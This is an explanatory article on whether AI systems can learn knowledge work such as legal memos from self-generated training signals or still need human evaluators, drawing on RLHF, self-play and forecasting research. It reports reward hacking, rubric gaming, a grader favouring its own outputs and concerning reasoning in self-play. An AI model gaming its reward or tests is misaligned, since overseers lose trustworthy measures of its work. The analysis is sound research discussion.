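# Can AI systems improve at knowledge work on their own, or do they still need human evaluators to catch errors?

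## How AI systems are trained for knowledge work, and where human judgement enters

Knowledge work is paid work whose product is information or judgement, such as legal advice, financial analysis, diagnosis, software or research. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, now do a good deal of it, including drafting contracts, building financial models and writing code. They often work as "agents" that carry out many steps without a person directing each one. Developers improve a model at such work largely by letting it try, scoring the attempts, and adjusting it so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. This requires a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. That is simple for a program learning the board game Go, because every game ends in a win or a loss, but legal advice has no such clear result. People in the field disagree about whether models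 can score this kind of work themselves or skilled people must keep doing it.

Most AI systems improve partly on their own and partly through feedback from human evaluators. Ahmad Al-Dahle, the chief technology officer of Airbnb, presents these as alternatives in his VentureBeat essay *The enterprise risk nobody is modeling*. He writes that AI systems need either a reliable way to improve on their own or human evaluators who can catch errors and give good feedback.

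A program can confirm that a memo reviewing a trademark licence opens, has a section on each clause and cites statutes that exist, but the memo can pass these checks and still be bad advice. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), a paper on a small language model for Japanese law, gives an example. The clause under review required the licensee to get consent before using the mark on similar goods. The model's review was fluent, listed missing royalties, an unclear term and weak quality control, and offered a redraft. It left out the reason for the clause, which is that misuse by the licensee lets anyone demand cancellation of the registration under Article 53 of Japan's Trademark Act. Nothing in the review looks wrong, so only a reader who knows trademark law would notice the omission.

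### The improvement loop

Suppose a developer wants a model to write better memos of this kind. The developer gives it the contract and asks for a memo eight times. The memos differ because language models choose words partly at random. The model is called the *generator* because it produces the answers or work products. A *verifier*, which may be a program, a model or a person, then scores each memo. These scores are the *training signal*, a term that also covers labels, corrections and any other information used in training to determine which outputs the model should repeat. Software then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make memos like the high-scoring ones more likely and memos like the low-scoring ones less likely. The process then repeats with another contract.

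Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training recipe, compares each output's score with the average for all outputs from the same request. If four memos score 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the average is 0.5, and their "advantages" (score minus average) are +0.4, 0, 0 and −0.4. The update makes outputs like the first memo more likely and outputs like the last less likely, while the middle two have no effect. (The original version also divides by the spread of scores within the group.) Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) used this recipe on competition mathematics in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, with eight answers to each of 32 problems per round, for 100 rounds. Even this small experiment produced 25,600 answers to score. A lawyer spending ten minutes on each of 25,600 memos would need about two working years, which explains why developers rarely have a person do the scoring itself.

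When every memo in a group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that contract. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026), a proposal for training legal AI, therefore recommends drawing fresh samples when every attempt fails and discarding the group when every attempt passes. The loop also uses only the model's own attempts, so if none of the eight memos mentions Article 53, no score can reward mentioning it. Such training may therefore amount to *sharpening*, which means making a model reliably produce what it could already produce some of the time, without giving it new ability.

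And nothing in the procedure asks whether a score was deserved. As Agnihotri and Kapoor observe, this kind of training can teach a model only what its reward can recognise. If the verifier happens to favour long memos, the memos get longer. When a model raises its score without doing the work the score was meant to measure, researchers call it *reward hacking*. Developers usually add a brake. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the usual objective as

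expected reward − β × KL(current model, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from where they began, and β sets how heavily that movement counts against it. The brake limits how far a bad score can drag the model. It contains no information about trademark law.

### Closed loops and outside checks

In a *closed loop*, the model that wrote the eight memos also scores them and receives no other score, label or correction. An *outside check* is a score that the model can neither produce nor alter. Examples include a lawyer's verdict on a memo and a measured outcome, such as whether the registration survived a challenge.

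The literature uses these words more loosely, which affects how its claims about self-improvement should be read. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, describe a "closed-loop lifecycle" but allow teacher models, verifiers and reward models inside it, as long as the process runs without continuous human involvement. Heydari and Leowald depart further from the strict sense, since "closes the loop" in their title refers to an independent checking program, which is an outside check.

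A coding agent can work without human intervention and still rely on an outside check. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a bug report, writes a fix, runs the project's tests, reads the error messages and tries again. Developers can later train the model on its successful and failed attempts. The tests are the outside check, provided the agent cannot edit them, and somebody had to write them.

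### Where the training signal comes from

The standard way to train a model on human judgement is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person compares two answers to the same request and marks which is better, perhaps on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". People can't mark every answer in a long training run, so developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers to predict which one a person would prefer. The usual formula, known as Bradley-Terry, sets the probability that A beats B at 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), where a and b are the answers' scores. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so answers about two different contracts can both score 2 without being equally good. People can also correct an answer, such as a memo, and the model being trained learns to imitate the corrected version.

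People can judge any work if they can tell good examples from bad, including matters of tone and strategy that nobody has managed to write down as rules. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the core intuition that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. He also points out that the preferred answer is often only the better of those available. If both memos miss the Article 53 risk, the evaluator still labels one of them as preferred. Evaluators also disagree with one another, and *inter-rater agreement* is how often two of them reach the same verdict when judging independently.

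**Programs.** A program can check some work by comparing a final answer with an answer key or by running code against tests. A training signal produced this way is called a *verifiable reward*. These checks cost little to run and stay consistent however many answers they cover, but they only work where correctness can be tested exactly. That includes mathematics with definite answers and much of programming, but not most of a contract memo.

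Law has more checkable parts than one might expect. Heydari and Leowald list deadlines, tax computations, eligibility rules and cross-references between statutes. Under the German Civil Code, a one-month period that starts from an event on 31 January ends on the last day of February, or on the next working day if that day falls on a weekend or public holiday. A program can calculate this correctly every time. They also cite the US Supreme Court's five-factor test for whether an activity affects interstate commerce enough for Congress to regulate it. A program could confirm that an argument addresses all five factors in the proper order, but it could not settle whether the activity is "economic in nature", which is what the lawyers would dispute.

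This scheme also needs people. Someone must turn the statute into code, and the code may encode the wrong rule, which Heydari and Leowald call the specification gap. They propose drawing the tests from legal commentary and worked examples, and sending cases at the edge of the model's ability to legal experts. The scheme is still a design, and they have not yet benchmarked it against other legal AI.

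A language model can also do the scoring, usually for work that no program can check. A model used this way is called an *automated grader*. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek uses simple rules or test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. Other tasks traditionally required RLHF with a great deal of human annotation. DeepSeek replaced that with a grader that uses rubrics (lists of weighted criteria for a task). The grader is the same model that is being trained, and it learns to judge and to answer at the same time. DeepSeek still uses human annotations, but describes them as a "minimal set". According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, the model Kimi K3 learned from a judge that writes its own rubric and ranks candidate answers in a tournament of paired comparisons.

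An automated grader can score almost any piece of work, but the score may not reflect quality. The grader can also depend on very little human judgement or a lot. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which covers a system for Indian languages, two models wrote candidate answers and a third labelled the better one. The developers trained a judge on such labels and acknowledge that they have not validated it against the preferences of people who use those languages. Agnihotri and Kapoor's grader has no access to the answer key while it scores, but it is not a closed loop by the strict definition because they first tuned its confidence on 1,024 answers already labelled right or wrong.

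### Three jobs for a human evaluator

Arguments about whether AI "still needs human evaluators" often run together three different jobs.

One way human judgement enters is through the production of training data, which includes setting the tasks as well as providing the preferences, corrections and labels described above. Lambert reports that, besides preference data, the main use of human data today is writing prompts and hard problems at the edge of what models can do. A person who writes a difficult contract problem shapes the training even if a machine marks every answer.

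Human judgement also enters when developers measure whether a system has improved. A developer needs to know whether a new version writes better memos than the old one, but doesn't have to train on the evaluators' verdicts. Lambert notes that when a chatbot shows a user two replies and asks which is better, the company may train on the choice or may only use it to compare models. Comparing longer work takes more effort. The judging page in *CoArena* (2026), a system for comparing AI agents, shows two complete runs of one task side by side with the agents' names hidden. The judge can replay each step and open each delivered file, then pick a side, call a tie, reject both or abstain.

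A model's evaluation has to be separate from its training signal, or a model that has learned to score well with its grader will look like one that has learned law. Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore tested their trained models only against reference answers, never with the reward model. The grading in the trademark example above was less clear-cut. A lawyer-supervised committee had written the official commentary on the contracts. Claude Opus 5.5, a model made by Anthropic, reduced that commentary to a few points per clause and marked each review against them. The automatic grading therefore relied on a standard that came from lawyers. Opus was also one of the systems being compared, and *XLaw-JP-27B* warns that Opus may have favoured its own answers.

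The remaining human job is to catch errors in finished work before anyone relies on it. *PolicyGuard* (2026) presents a system that reviews non-disclosure agreements against a company's policies. The design requires qualified staff to check the system's output before any negotiation, approval or legal decision. The reviewer verifies and corrects a first draft instead of writing the assessment from scratch.

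Such a correction fixes one memo but does not by itself improve the next. Tayal and colleagues distinguish feedback by whether its effect persists. A comment such as "step 3 has an error" can redirect a single attempt without changing the model, while the same comment, used as training data, changes every later answer. As a middle course, a firm can put the lesson into a *skill file*, a package of written instructions and scripts that an agent loads whenever it does that kind of task. The model's parameters stay the same, but the agent has the advice about Article 53 next time.

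An AI system can stop needing people for training but still need them to measure its quality or check its finished work. A coding model might learn entirely from tests while a senior engineer still reads each change before it goes live, because the tests do not cover security or readability. Nobody checks every summary of a routine meeting, but the developer may still want people to compare a sample of summaries from the old and new versions of the system. A training run may need tens of thousands of human verdicts and a measurement a few hundred, while the amount of checking grows with the amount of finished work.

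### Three views

Yang and colleagues argue that models should increasingly supply their own training signal, because expert labels are scarce and a model may learn little more from human feedback once it is as capable as the people providing it. This depends on whether a model can recognise its own errors, which researchers study as the "generation-verification gap".

Al-Dahle argues that human experts still need to catch AI systems' errors, at least for now, because the rules of professional work keep changing and it may take years to find out whether a diagnosis was right.

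On the remaining view, experts should write down what good work looks like, as a rubric, and leave the grading to machines.

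## The view that models can supply their own training signal

The main precedent for this view is AlphaZero, a program that the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017. DeepMind gave AlphaZero only the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and had it learn each game by playing against itself. For each position, a neural network estimated which moves were promising and who would win. A search procedure then explored possible continuations and usually found better moves than the network had rated highest. Training adjusted the network to match the search's choices and the result of each game, and the improved network played the next games. Within 24 hours AlphaZero was beating the strongest existing programs at all three games.

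AlphaZero trained by playing against itself, so its practice got harder as it improved. The rules of the game provided a perfect outside check, so nobody needed to judge its moves.

### Learning from consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI systems should learn open-ended tasks in a similar way, and predict that data from agents' own experience will eventually surpass human data in scale and quality. David Silver led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, the study of learning by trial and error. They concede that agents like AlphaZero never moved beyond games, which have one exact reward, to the messier problems of ordinary life. Language models took on those problems by learning from human text, but in the process they lost AlphaZero's ability to discover knowledge for itself.

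Silver and Sutton argue, in part, that developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the human data that could improve a strong model in mathematics, coding and science. Existing data also doesn't contain new discoveries, such as theorems that nobody has thought of yet.

Silver and Sutton also object to human evaluation itself. An expert who marks a health assistant's advice as good is predicting that the advice would work, without waiting to see whether it does. They call this "human prejudgement" and think it limits performance, because "the agent cannot discover better strategies that are underappreciated by the human rater". An agent that learned to reason from expert answers 5,000 years ago, they suggest, might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by testing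 it against the world.

Silver and Sutton would therefore replace prejudgement with "grounded" rewards, which measure what happened. A health assistant could learn from the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and an AI tutor could learn from exam results. People can supply grounded rewards too, for example by eating a cake and reporting that it tasted good. An expert who only reads the recipe is predicting how the cake will turn out. People would still give feedback under this scheme, but they would report the effects of the work instead of assessing the work itself.

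A single measurement may not capture what a user wants, so Silver and Sutton suggest using a second neural network to turn a goal such as "improve my fitness" into a reward by selecting and combining measurements. The system would then adjust the combination over time according to how satisfied the user is. They write that this way "a small amount of human data may facilitate a large amount of ...", but they only sketch the idea and report no experiment testing it.

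Consequences also take time to appear. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that nobody can complete a drug trial overnight, and they count the delay as a possible safety benefit because it would slow AI self-improvement. But the delay is a serious handicap for professional work. If a trademark memo omits the risk of cancellation, the omission may have no measurable effect for years, or ever.

People who hold this view also disagree about what counts as experience. Sutton defines it as "the data you get when you interact with the world", NUS News reports. That seems to exclude problems and answers that a model writes for itself. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and Khurram Javed, who co-founded the company Oak Lab, call such synthetic data "a big mistake". Yang and colleagues instead consider generating such data the most autonomous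 way for a model to acquire it, since the model needs no environment.

### Self-play for language models

In Go, every game against an equal opponent is a fresh problem of about the right difficulty. A language model has no such supply, so somebody has to write its problems. Self-play hands that job to the model:

1. One copy of the model, the proposer, writes a task.
2. Another copy, the solver, attempts the task several times.
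3. A verifier scores the attempts, and the solver trains on the scores.
4. The proposer earns a reward that depends on how often the solver succeeded. Tasks that the solver always or never gets right earn little or nothing, because the solver learns nothing from them.
5. The improved copies start again.

Three systems from 2025 follow this pattern and differ mainly in how they score the attempts.

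In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used the programming language Python as the verifier. Their proposer writes a small program and an input for it, and Python runs the program to get the output. For example, if the program sorts a list and removes duplicates, and the input is 3, 1, 3, the output is 1, 3. In one kind of task, the solver sees the program and the input and has to predict the output. In another, it sees the program and the output and has to find an input that produces it. In a third, it sees several inputs and outputs with a short description and has to write the program. Because Python computes the output, the answer key is right even when the model could not have worked out the output itself.

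Before accepting a task, the system confirms that the program runs, avoids certain risky packages and gives the same output when run twice. The proposer's reward is 0 if the solver always fails or always succeeds, and otherwise 1 minus the solver's success rate. The proposer therefore receives 0.875 for a task the solver gets right in one of eight attempts, and 0.125 for one it gets right in seven.

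Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model with 7 billion parameters, and a single example program that returns its input unchanged. Training raised the model's average over coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model, trained on 57,000 curated problems. Most of the gain came in mathematics, where the score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 even though the model had practised only on programs. The gain grew with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters gained only 3.2, so the choice of starting model matters as well as its size. The Llama version also occasionally produced reasoning that Zhao and colleagues found concerning, which they called the "uh-oh moment", and Python's check could not catch this because it covers only whether answers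 are right.

In *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a solver model answers each mathematics question ten times, and the most common answer becomes the label, without any code being run. This works even when most answers are wrong, as long as the wrong answers differ from one another. For example, if four answers are right and the other six are all different, the right answer still wins the vote. But if the model makes the same mistake most of the time, that mistake becomes the label.

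R-Zero rewards the model that proposes questions by 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the share of ten answers to a question that match the most common one. The reward is 1 when five answers agree and 0.2 when nine do. R-Zero reduces the reward for questions that resemble others in the batch. From 8,000 candidate questions per round, it keeps those on which between three and seven answers agree.

R-Zero raised the average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, from 42.6 to 49.9 according to the paper's results table, though the abstract gives a smaller gain of 6.5 points. In the same table, Absolute Zero raised the model's score to 46.4. R-Zero had the advantage of practising on mathematics, but it is still striking that training on answers chosen by vote did so well against training with a real answer key.

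The labels got worse with each round. Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and compared the labels with answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they assumed was always right. A second comparison, with Google's Gemini as the reference, gave lower figures.

| Round | Labels matching GPT-4o | Labels matching Gemini | Average mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 71.0% | 48.1 |
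| 2 | 69% | 56.2% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63% | 48.8% | 49.1 |
| 4 | – | 42.2% | 46.5 |

The questions were getting harder, as the solver from round 1 scored 59% on that round's questions and 47% on those from round 3. The model still improved for three rounds before its score fell, so this kind of training can tolerate many wrong labels. Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels fully explain the fall, because their smallest model began to decline while about 71% of its labels were still right.

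In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) gave a 3-billion-parameter model only a topic, such as algebra word problems. The model wrote its own problems and then tried to solve them. For arithmetic and algebra, they scored its answers by voting. For coding, the model also wrote five tests for each problem, and a solution's score was the share of tests it passed. Accuracy rose from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44% to 60% on linear equations. A coding version of the model went from 32% to 39.1% on competition programming problems.

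Chen and colleagues also ran a control that rewarded the model only for putting its answers in the required format. The model trained this way reached 82.6% on multiplication and 55.3% on linear equations. Better formatting could therefore account for about 70% of the gain on linear equations, but less than half of the gain on multiplication.

The coding experiment ran code, but this was a weaker check than Absolute Zero had. Running a solution in Python shows whether it passes a test, but not whether the model gave the test the wrong expected output. Absolute Zero had an outside check on every answer, while R-Zero had none.

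### From exact answers to open-ended work

Voting doesn't work for a contract memo, because no two memos will be identical. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) adds a third model, a judge, which scores open-ended answers and improves alongside the proposer and solver. *J-Zero* trains the judge on pairs of answers, labelling one as better based on how each was produced. The solver's answer should beat the proposer's, since only the solver has practised answering. An answer that the system assembles from smaller subtasks should beat one that the solver writes in a single attempt.

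Chu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to check these assumptions. It preferred the solver's answer in 88% of pairs in the first round and about 66% later. It preferred the assembled answer only 21% of the time at first, but 70 to 80% in later rounds, once the solver could handle the subtasks.

The 4-billion-parameter model improved through all ten rounds. Its score on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that includes business communication and planning, rose from 6.2 to 28.6. Progress levelled off after about three rounds when the judge was fixed. Chu and colleagues conclude that "a self-evolving model can improve only as far as its evaluator can see".

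This is the self-play result most relevant to professional work, but the system was already built partly on human preferences. The judge began as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model whose developers used both people and AI to assemble its preference data. AlpacaEval also relies on an automated evaluator, so the higher score means that another model rated the answers higher, and no experts checked them.

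*R-Zero*'s decline after three rounds may not be typical of self-play. *MM-Zero* (2026) applies a similar method to models that read images as well as text. One model's accuracy on visual mathematics rose from 50.7% to 54.1% in three rounds, and average accuracy was still rising after five rounds.

### What a near-perfect verifier allows

Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which every step must follow from axioms, definitions or earlier results. A small program checks the steps and rejects any proof with a gap, however convincing it looks. A developer can therefore let a model make millions of attempts without paying anyone to read them. Silver and Sutton give the example of DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by interacting with a formal proving system. AlphaProof became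 the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

In December 2026 OpenAI released six papers in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. The model found a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted the central theorem, which establishes one such space. The papers give infinitely many such spaces.

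OpenAI's model found two proofs, and Lean has so far checked only one. The other builds on methods that the mathematician Kim Morrison helped develop. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) jokes that without a Lean proof "maybe it is nonsense", and invites readers to have their own AIs try writing one. Lean was checking a finished result here, so AlphaProof is the clearer example of a formal checker supplying the training signal.

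Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement as written, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the statement matches the conjecture as people understood it. Reading one statement is much less work than reading the whole proof. Legal advice has no checker comparable to Lean, and even proofs in ordinary prose need a trained model to check them, as in DeepSeek's DeepSeekMath-V2.

### Feedback from models and from users

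A model's judgment may still replace a person's where no program can check the work. Anthropic tried this in 2022 with Constitutional AI. Its researchers wrote a list of principles, and the model criticised its own answers against them, rewrote the answers and learned to imitate the rewrites. A model then compared pairs of answers by the same principles, and its choices trained a reward model, as human choices do in RLHF. These choices replaced human labels about harmfulness, so people did not have to apply the principles to thousands of answers one by one, though they still labelled helpfulness. Tayal and colleagues credit the method with showing that models can evaluate outputs against written principles.

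Users can also supply a signal once a system is in use. Cursor, a code editor, trains its autocomplete model on whether programmers accept or reject the edits it suggests. Suppose the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. These rewards train the model to suggest an edit only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Programmers accept or reject edits as part of their normal work, so the company does not have to hire evaluators.

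Each acceptance is still a human judgement, and the programmer often makes it before running the code. In Silver and Sutton's terms, that is closer to judging a cake by its recipe than by tasting it. People can accept work with errors in it, such as code with a bug or a client memo that leaves out the risk of cancellation. It would be better grounded to measure whether the code caused a fault in the following month, but the result comes later and a fault can have many causes.

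### Testable claims about professional work

The argument that models can supply their own training signal for professional work depends on several testable claims. The trademark memo can illustrate them.

- A model can pick out its better work. Let it choose the best of eight memos, then have lawyers compare that memo with one drawn at random, without telling them which is which.
- Training on its own choices adds ability. If thousands of memos from the original model never mention the cancellation risk, and memos from the self-trained model do, the training has added more than reliability.
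- The model's scores stay accurate as training goes on. Experts would grade a sample of memos from every round. A growing gap between their grades and the model's, like the fall in R-Zero's label accuracy, would count against the claim.
- Practice on checkable tasks improves work that no program can check. *Absolute Zero* reports a gain in mathematics from practice on programs, but both have exact answers. A better test would train a model only on code and mathematics, and have lawyers compare its memos from before and after.
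- Early reactions predict later outcomes. A law firm could look at whether the memos its clients accepted without changes led to fewer disputes and cancelled registrations than the ones they sent back.

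## The view that human experts must go on catching the errors

Ahmad Al-Dahle led generative AI at Meta, including the team behind its Llama models, before he joined Airbnb in January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Airbnb Hires Meta’s Head of Generative AI as New Tech Chief* (2026). In his VentureBeat essay of May 2026, he denies that knowledge work can follow AlphaZero's example. The argument has five premises:

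1. To keep improving at knowledge work, AI systems need either reliable self-improvement or human evaluators.
2. Self-play worked in Go because the rules are complete and permanent, and the result is quick and clear.
3. Professional rules keep changing. Legislatures pass new laws, and a legal strategy that worked in 2022 may fail once a jurisdiction has changed its interpretation.
4. Professional results, such as whether a diagnosis was right, can be slow and unclear.
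5. Without stable rules and a clear result, a system cannot improve on its own.

Al-Dahle concludes that people must stay involved in evaluation. He adds that a rubric covers only what its author knew to measure, so a model trained hard against one becomes good at satisfying the rubric, which may not be the same as being right. He also warns that companies are automating the junior work, such as document review and first-pass research, through which beginners learn to evaluate.

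Premises 2 to 4 are hard to dispute, and the argument depends mostly on premise 5. Al-Dahle must be using "on its own" to mean without people's verdicts, because AlphaZero relied on an outside check. Premise 5 therefore amounts to the claim that only an expert's verdict can serve as the outside check when rules change and results come late.

### Late and unreliable results

Waiting for outcomes is less of a problem if a developer can train on past cases. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a model to forecast events that had already happened. The model saw only news from before a cutoff date and gave the probability of a later event. A second model, with access to later news, determined what had happened. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the first model had given to the actual outcome, which punishes confident mistakes. A forecast of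 80% earned −0.22 if the event happened and −1.61 if it didn't.

They trained the model on 5,120 such questions and tested it on 293 others that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), fell from 0.247 to 0.179. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25, so the model barely beat that before training. After training, it also beat a model with seven times as many parameters, which scored 0.211.

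*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains forecasting models on real outcomes. Each evening the system gives an agent questions about the next day's events, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F. The agent must search the web at least once before it gives a probability. A day later the system looks up the answers, assigns rewards to the stored attempts and updates the model. Three open models became more accurate and better calibrated over successive rounds without anyone grading their forecasts.

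Forecasting has a changing environment and delayed results, so premise 5 is too strong as a general rule. But the delays here were a day in one case and at most several weeks in the other. Turtel and colleagues mention court decisions as outcomes that could supply labels, and a developer could in principle collect trademark licences from 2010 and look up which registrations survived. The law is more likely to have changed since then in older cases, though. Premises 3 and 4 are stronger together than alone.

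Unlike forecasts, alternative pieces of advice can't all be tested against what happens, and this may matter more than the delay. A model's eight probabilities for the same event can all be scored once the outcome is known, but if it writes eight memos, the client follows at most one, and nobody finds out how the others would have turned out.

Even the one result can mislead, since bad advice sometimes turns out well. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how much error of this kind training can stand. They define J as the share of good answers that the verifier approves minus the share of bad answers that it approves. A verifier that approves 70% of good memos and 40% of bad ones has a J of 0.3. In their simplest model of GRPO, the probability p of a bad answer changes at the rate

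dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the spread of the scores. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. When J is above zero, errors slow the learning but the model ends up in the same place. At zero it learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse. Rad and colleagues then trained a small model to write Python with deliberately corrupted scores, and its progress reversed at the point they had predicted.

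Random errors are easier to handle than systematic ones. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) studied 600 examples from a public dataset for turning plain questions into database queries, and corrected faults in 372 of them. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5 to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. This is compatible with Rad and colleagues' result. When the answer key for a question is wrong, the verifier rejects right answers and approves the wrong answer that matches the key, so J is negative for that question even if the verifier is good on average. A grader who doesn't know about Article 53 would likewise reject correct memos that mention it.

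Zhu and Kang corrected human annotators' mistakes, so their result supports careful labelling, whoever does it. Human experts also need feedback to develop good judgement. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, argue that the quality of an intuitive judgement depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn it. They rate medicine fairly high on predictability and long-term political forecasting at zero, in a passage that appears on the blog gaddeswarup (2011). Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, say the feedback has to be immediate and accurate, but Collins notes in *Expertise* that judges get no rapid feedback on their parole decisions.

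A lawyer who never hears which licences led to cancelled registrations won't learn this from years of practice. Premise 4 therefore counts against experts as well as models wherever good judgement depends on having seen the results. The premise matters less where the answer follows from a text. A lawyer who knows the statute can spot the missing warning about Article 53 without having watched a client lose a trademark.

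### Rules that change

When a legislature amends a statute, a model needs the new wording, which is different from needing an expert to grade its work. The model can look up the wording, as the agents in *FutureWorld* look up news, or a firm can add the change to a skill file. Premise 3 establishes that models need new information, much of which people will go on producing as legislators and judges.

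However, having the information may not be enough. *Large language models and scientific discourse* (2026), a paper in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, describes a failure called "overshadowing", which occurs when the existing discussion of a question is so dominant that models repeat the standard answer even after a small change has made it nonsensical. For example, in the Monty Hall problem, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another with no prize behind it, and the contestant does better by switching to the third. That advice would be absurd if the doors were glass. The paper reports that a panel of models and a panel of people gave starkly different answers to a newly invented version of the problem, and concludes that the intelligence is "in the humans not the LLMs".

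This is probably the best case for premise 3. An amended statute is also a small change to a familiar text, and almost everything a model has learned about the statute will concern the old wording. But the paper also predicts that models will soon agree with people again on the new puzzle. If they do so by learning from what people write about it, they still depend on people's writing, though not on people to grade their answers.

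Expert verdicts are hardest to replace just after a rule changes, when no court has applied it and there are no outcomes to measure or commentary to learn from. An experienced lawyer's opinion is only a prediction at that point, but it may be the best signal available. Someone also has to notice when existing checks have gone out of date, because a test written in 2022 will still give high scores to the strategy that worked in 2022. Keeping the checks current takes far less expert time than grading every memo.

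### Judgement that experts cannot put into words

Part of Al-Dahle's objection to rubrics is that experts have a "felt sense that something is off" which they can't write down. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962), by the philosopher who developed the best-known account of such knowledge, starts by observing that people can ride a bicycle without being able to say how they keep their balance. A cyclist focuses on the ride as a whole and relies on many small muscle movements without focusing on them. Focusing on the parts spoils the performance, as when a batsman looks at the bat instead of the ball and misses.

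Polanyi thought that recognising things works the same way. People know a familiar face at a glance, but any description they give of it would fit millions of others. He included medical diagnosis, because a student who has learned the symptoms from a textbook still has to learn to recognise them in patients. Teachers can pass such skills on, he argued, but only because the pupil makes an intelligent effort and discovers what the teacher could not say.

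A related argument is that no set of rules can replace judgment entirely. Nyíri (1988), in *Tradition and Practical Knowledge*, recalls Kant's remark that a physician or judge may know the rules well enough to teach them and still apply them badly. If applying a rule always required another rule, the chain would never end, so at some point a person has to judge without one. A rubric for contract memos might award points for "flagging serious risks", but the grader still has to decide which risks are serious.

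None of this shows that a machine can't acquire the judgement. Nyíri quotes Polanyi as saying that a doctor learns to recognise a particular heart sound by listening to cases that authorities say have it and cases that don't. Training a model on labelled examples follows the same method, and in RLHF evaluators choose the better answer without having to explain why. Nyíri found it "quite disturbing" that the diagnostic programs of the 1980s could apply rules without any apprenticeship, although their builders had to extract the knowledge from experts bit by bit.

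Tacit knowledge is therefore a better argument against relying on written criteria alone than against automating evaluation. Al-Dahle's premise about rubrics still holds, since no list of criteria is complete, but how much the gaps matter will vary by task. Someone or something also has to supply the labels, which for the heart sound could be an experienced doctor or perhaps a later scan.

### When a correct answer is not the goal

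Catching errors is a smaller problem in mathematics, because a program can check a formal proof. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners still object to AI companies' use of mathematical problems as a benchmark. Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that they published the declaration on 11 September, a week after AI solved one of the field's biggest open problems.

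The medallists accept that models can solve major problems, but call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A solution used to be a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify it, often for years, until students could learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that AI companies will produce solutions faster than anyone can discuss and simplify them, and that the ideas behind these solutions will never become part of what mathematicians know.

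Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees that people learn from problems they fail to solve. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and instead found that repeatedly taking differences of the nth powers leads to the constant n!. (The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 have differences 3, 5, 7, whose own differences are 2 and 2.) But he says some mathematicians want understanding mainly as a way to solve problems, and he doesn't think they are wrong. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains two further objections. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher, points out that universities were rewarding mathematicians for the number of papers they produced long before AI. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that mathematicians already build on theorems they haven't fully digested.

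The medallists' point applies less directly to a client asking whether a licence is safe, who mostly needs a correct answer. But measured outcomes can be poor proxies in professional work too. A model rewarded for winning lawsuits might learn to advise against any claim that could lose, including claims worth the risk. Someone who knows what the client wants has to choose what to reward, even if nobody grades individual answers.

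### Responsibility and the next generation

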